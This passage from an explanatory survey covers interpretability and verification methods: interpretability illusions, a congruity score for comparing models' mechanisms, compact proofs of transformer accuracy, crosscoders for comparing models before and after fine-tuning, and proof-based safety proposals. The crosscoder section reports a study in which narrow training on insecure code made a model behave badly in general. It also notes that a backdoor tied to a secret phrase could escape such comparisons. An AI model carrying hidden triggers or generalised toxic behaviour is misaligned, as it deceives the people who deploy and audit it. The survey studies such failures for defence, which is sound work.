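Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction in a layer separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues had already called related cases interpretability illusions because the swaps use directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a network's real variables may partly lie along such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead object that the map joins two directions that are unrelated in the model's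 own calculation.

They also found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. Researchers had suggested that the model uses a variable for carrying the one. Swaps made with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to confirm this. Putting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81.

But when they removed the two directions involved, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss. They could also connect the same carry information to changes of amounts other than ten, which makes no sense if the model uses it to carry.

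### Asking whether two models share an algorithm

It is hard to state the algorithm that a large model uses, so it would help to know whether the model works like a smaller one that researchers already understand. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine this without stating the algorithm. In their terms, an interpretation is an account of how a model works, and an implementation is any model that fits that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

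Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva create some by changing parts of a model that do not matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm the same. They then compare models by how well a linear formula can convert one model's internal values into the other's. They reason that if two models share an interpretation, suitable changes to one should make it resemble the other.

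In each round, the method makes a variant of each model and checks whether the variant is closer to its own original than to the other model. That gives two comparisons per round. If s is the total number of comparisons in which the variant is closer to its original, then after n rounds

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models are indistinguishable, a variant should be closer to its own original in about half of the 2n comparisons, so s/n and the congruity should both be near 1. If a variant is always closer to its own original, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

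Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They compared 100 variants of each program. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how similar two methods were.

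They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task with two names. Earlier studies had found that each family uses its own circuit. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that researchers could learn how Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model does the task by studying the version with 160 million weights. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to certain GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

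In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how the same GPT-2 model predicts the next token and how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but no higher for articles and prepositions. They think that grammar alone may be enough to predict a full stop, while choosing between "a" and "the" often depends on meaning.

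The method still requires some knowledge of how the models work. In the second experiment, the researchers knew which parts of the language models they could change because earlier studies had identified the circuits. The scores are also estimates from sampled sentences.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect similar internal values to equivalent interpretations. If the internal values of two models differ by more than certain error terms allow, their interpretations must differ too. The bound in the other direction becomes weak when an interpretation leaves out many details, because such an interpretation has widely different implementations. The theorems assume a limit on the difference between the models' outputs, which is one of the error terms, so neither bound shows that two models give the same answer on every input.

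### Turning an explanation into a proof

Jenner conjectures that if two circuits have a short proof that they compute the same function, the proof works by showing that their structures are similar. He would not be surprised, though, if any precise version of this conjecture turned out to be false. The conjecture does fit the proofs for divided training plans, which work because both programs apply the same operations to matching numbers. It also suggests that understanding a network's structure could shorten a proof about it.

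In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. In the main version, the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, and the transformer has one attention layer with one head. Running the transformer on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64. Lists of ten numbers would require about 10¹⁸ runs.

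The transformer mostly works by paying the most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can use this to cover many lists at once. In a simplified version that ignores the order of the numbers, let w(t) be the exponential of the attention score for the number t. Let r(t) be the lead that t gives the right answer over its strongest rival, which is negative if t favours a rival. The transformer is certain to answer correctly if

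w(t₁)r(t₁) + w(t₂)r(t₂) + w(t₃)r(t₃) + w(t₄)r(t₄) > 0

Suppose the largest number has w = 20 and r = 5, and w × r is at least −8 for every smaller number. The sum is then at least 100 − 3 × 8 = 76, so the transformer is right about every list with this largest number, whatever the other three are. The attention scores also depend on the last number in the list, so the proof has to repeat the check for each possible last number. This means checking at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, even for longer lists.

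The transformer is counted as wrong on any list where the proof does not show that its answer is correct, so the result is a lower bound on its accuracy. On the other lists, the proof shows that the transformer is equivalent to the function "largest number".

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to transformers trained from 151 random starting points. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the transformer and generally gave weaker bounds. Proofs based on more faithful explanations of the transformer gave tighter bounds.

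A very short proof requires replacing the transformer's matrices with simpler approximations, such as a single direction that measures how large a number is. The resulting errors have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof must allow for the largest possible error at each step, even though these worst cases may never occur together. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle to their approach.

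In a 2025 study, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues extended compact proofs to networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They used their explanation of these networks to write a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bound on accuracy, though they had seemed plausible. The task has only 14,400 inputs, so the proofs are more useful for testing explanations than for saving time.

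Solvers for small feedforward networks can also provide guarantees about circuits. In 2026 Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan used them to search image classifiers for circuits that provably agree with the full network, within a tolerance, on every input in a continuous region. The method is still limited to networks and regions small enough for the solvers to handle.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

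Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Someone who has studied the original model may only want to know what changed. The weights are hard to interpret, so researchers compare the two models' features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal values that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a request for medical advice.

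In 2024 researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features for two models. If a and a′ are the two models' internal values for the same token, it looks for an approximation of the form

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

a′ ≈ f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

Each number f measures how strongly a feature is present, and only a few are above zero for any one token. The directions d and d′ show how each model represents the feature. If d is close to zero and d′ is not, the feature seems to be new in the fine-tuned model.

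Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that many of these apparently new features also existed in the original model, where the crosscoder's training method had hidden them. With a different training method, they compared the original and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found features for false information and personal questions, and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

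Researchers at OpenAI used a related method in 2025 to study why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. They found a feature linked to toxic characters that became more active after this training. Strengthening the feature made the original model behave worse, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

Comparing features can suggest what to test, but it cannot prove that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. The sums only approximate the internal values, and a behaviour may depend on what they leave out. The crosscoder also learns its features from sample texts. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a secret phrase that never occurs in the sample, nothing in the sample would lead the crosscoder to learn a feature for it. Even if all the features look the same in both models, later layers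 may use them differently. None of these methods gives a limit on how much the two models' outputs can differ on an untested text.

### Replacing the network with code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious use of interpretability in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They would train a neural network to do a task, then have an AI system extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The AI system would also write a proof that the code meets a specification, such as never sending private data to another computer. People would run the code only if a small, trusted program had checked the proof.

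The extracted code would not have to be equivalent to the network, as long as it did the task well enough and the proof was valid. People also would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a wrong proof would fail when checked, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested a first version of the extraction step on small recurrent networks. Their program, called MIPS, turns a network into a finite state machine, much like the methods for extracting automata, and then looks for a short formula that describes the machine. It produced working Python code for 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers. GPT-4 solved 30 of the tasks when given examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

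These tasks all have short solutions. A language model also contains a huge number of facts and loose associations, and there may be no short program that captures them. If the extracted code were as large and irregular as the original weights, proving anything about it could be just as hard.

### Can a specification cover the physical world?

Even if extraction were perfect, someone would still have to state what the code must do. "Never sends private data to another computer" can be defined in terms of the code and the machine it runs on, but "never harms anyone" has no agreed mathematical definition, and whether an action causes harm depends on what happens outside the computer.

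Andrew Dickson raised this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the world, and that the most serious dangers of AI involve systems too complex to model accurately. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of its effects on the human body. It would also require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are rarely available. He doubts that AI will solve these problems soon enough to help.

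Supporters of formal proofs have replied by making the guarantee more limited. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe systems with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The guarantee holds only relative to the model of the world, which people can inspect and improve separately. The model can also be cautious and allow for more possibilities than will occur. The proof may show that harm is unlikely instead of impossible.

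Another reply is to build systems whose safety depends on as little of the world as possible. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that runs only code with a valid proof and deletes its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it. A proof about such a device would need a model of the device and of possible attacks on it, but not of the human body or the economy.

These replies are more convincing for narrow specifications than for broad ones. A cautious model can cover a range of temperatures or voltages because engineers know which quantities matter. For a system that gives advice to millions of people, nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, so a model may leave out what causes harm. Moore's result about experiments also applies to the model of the world, since no finite set of observations can show that the model is complete.
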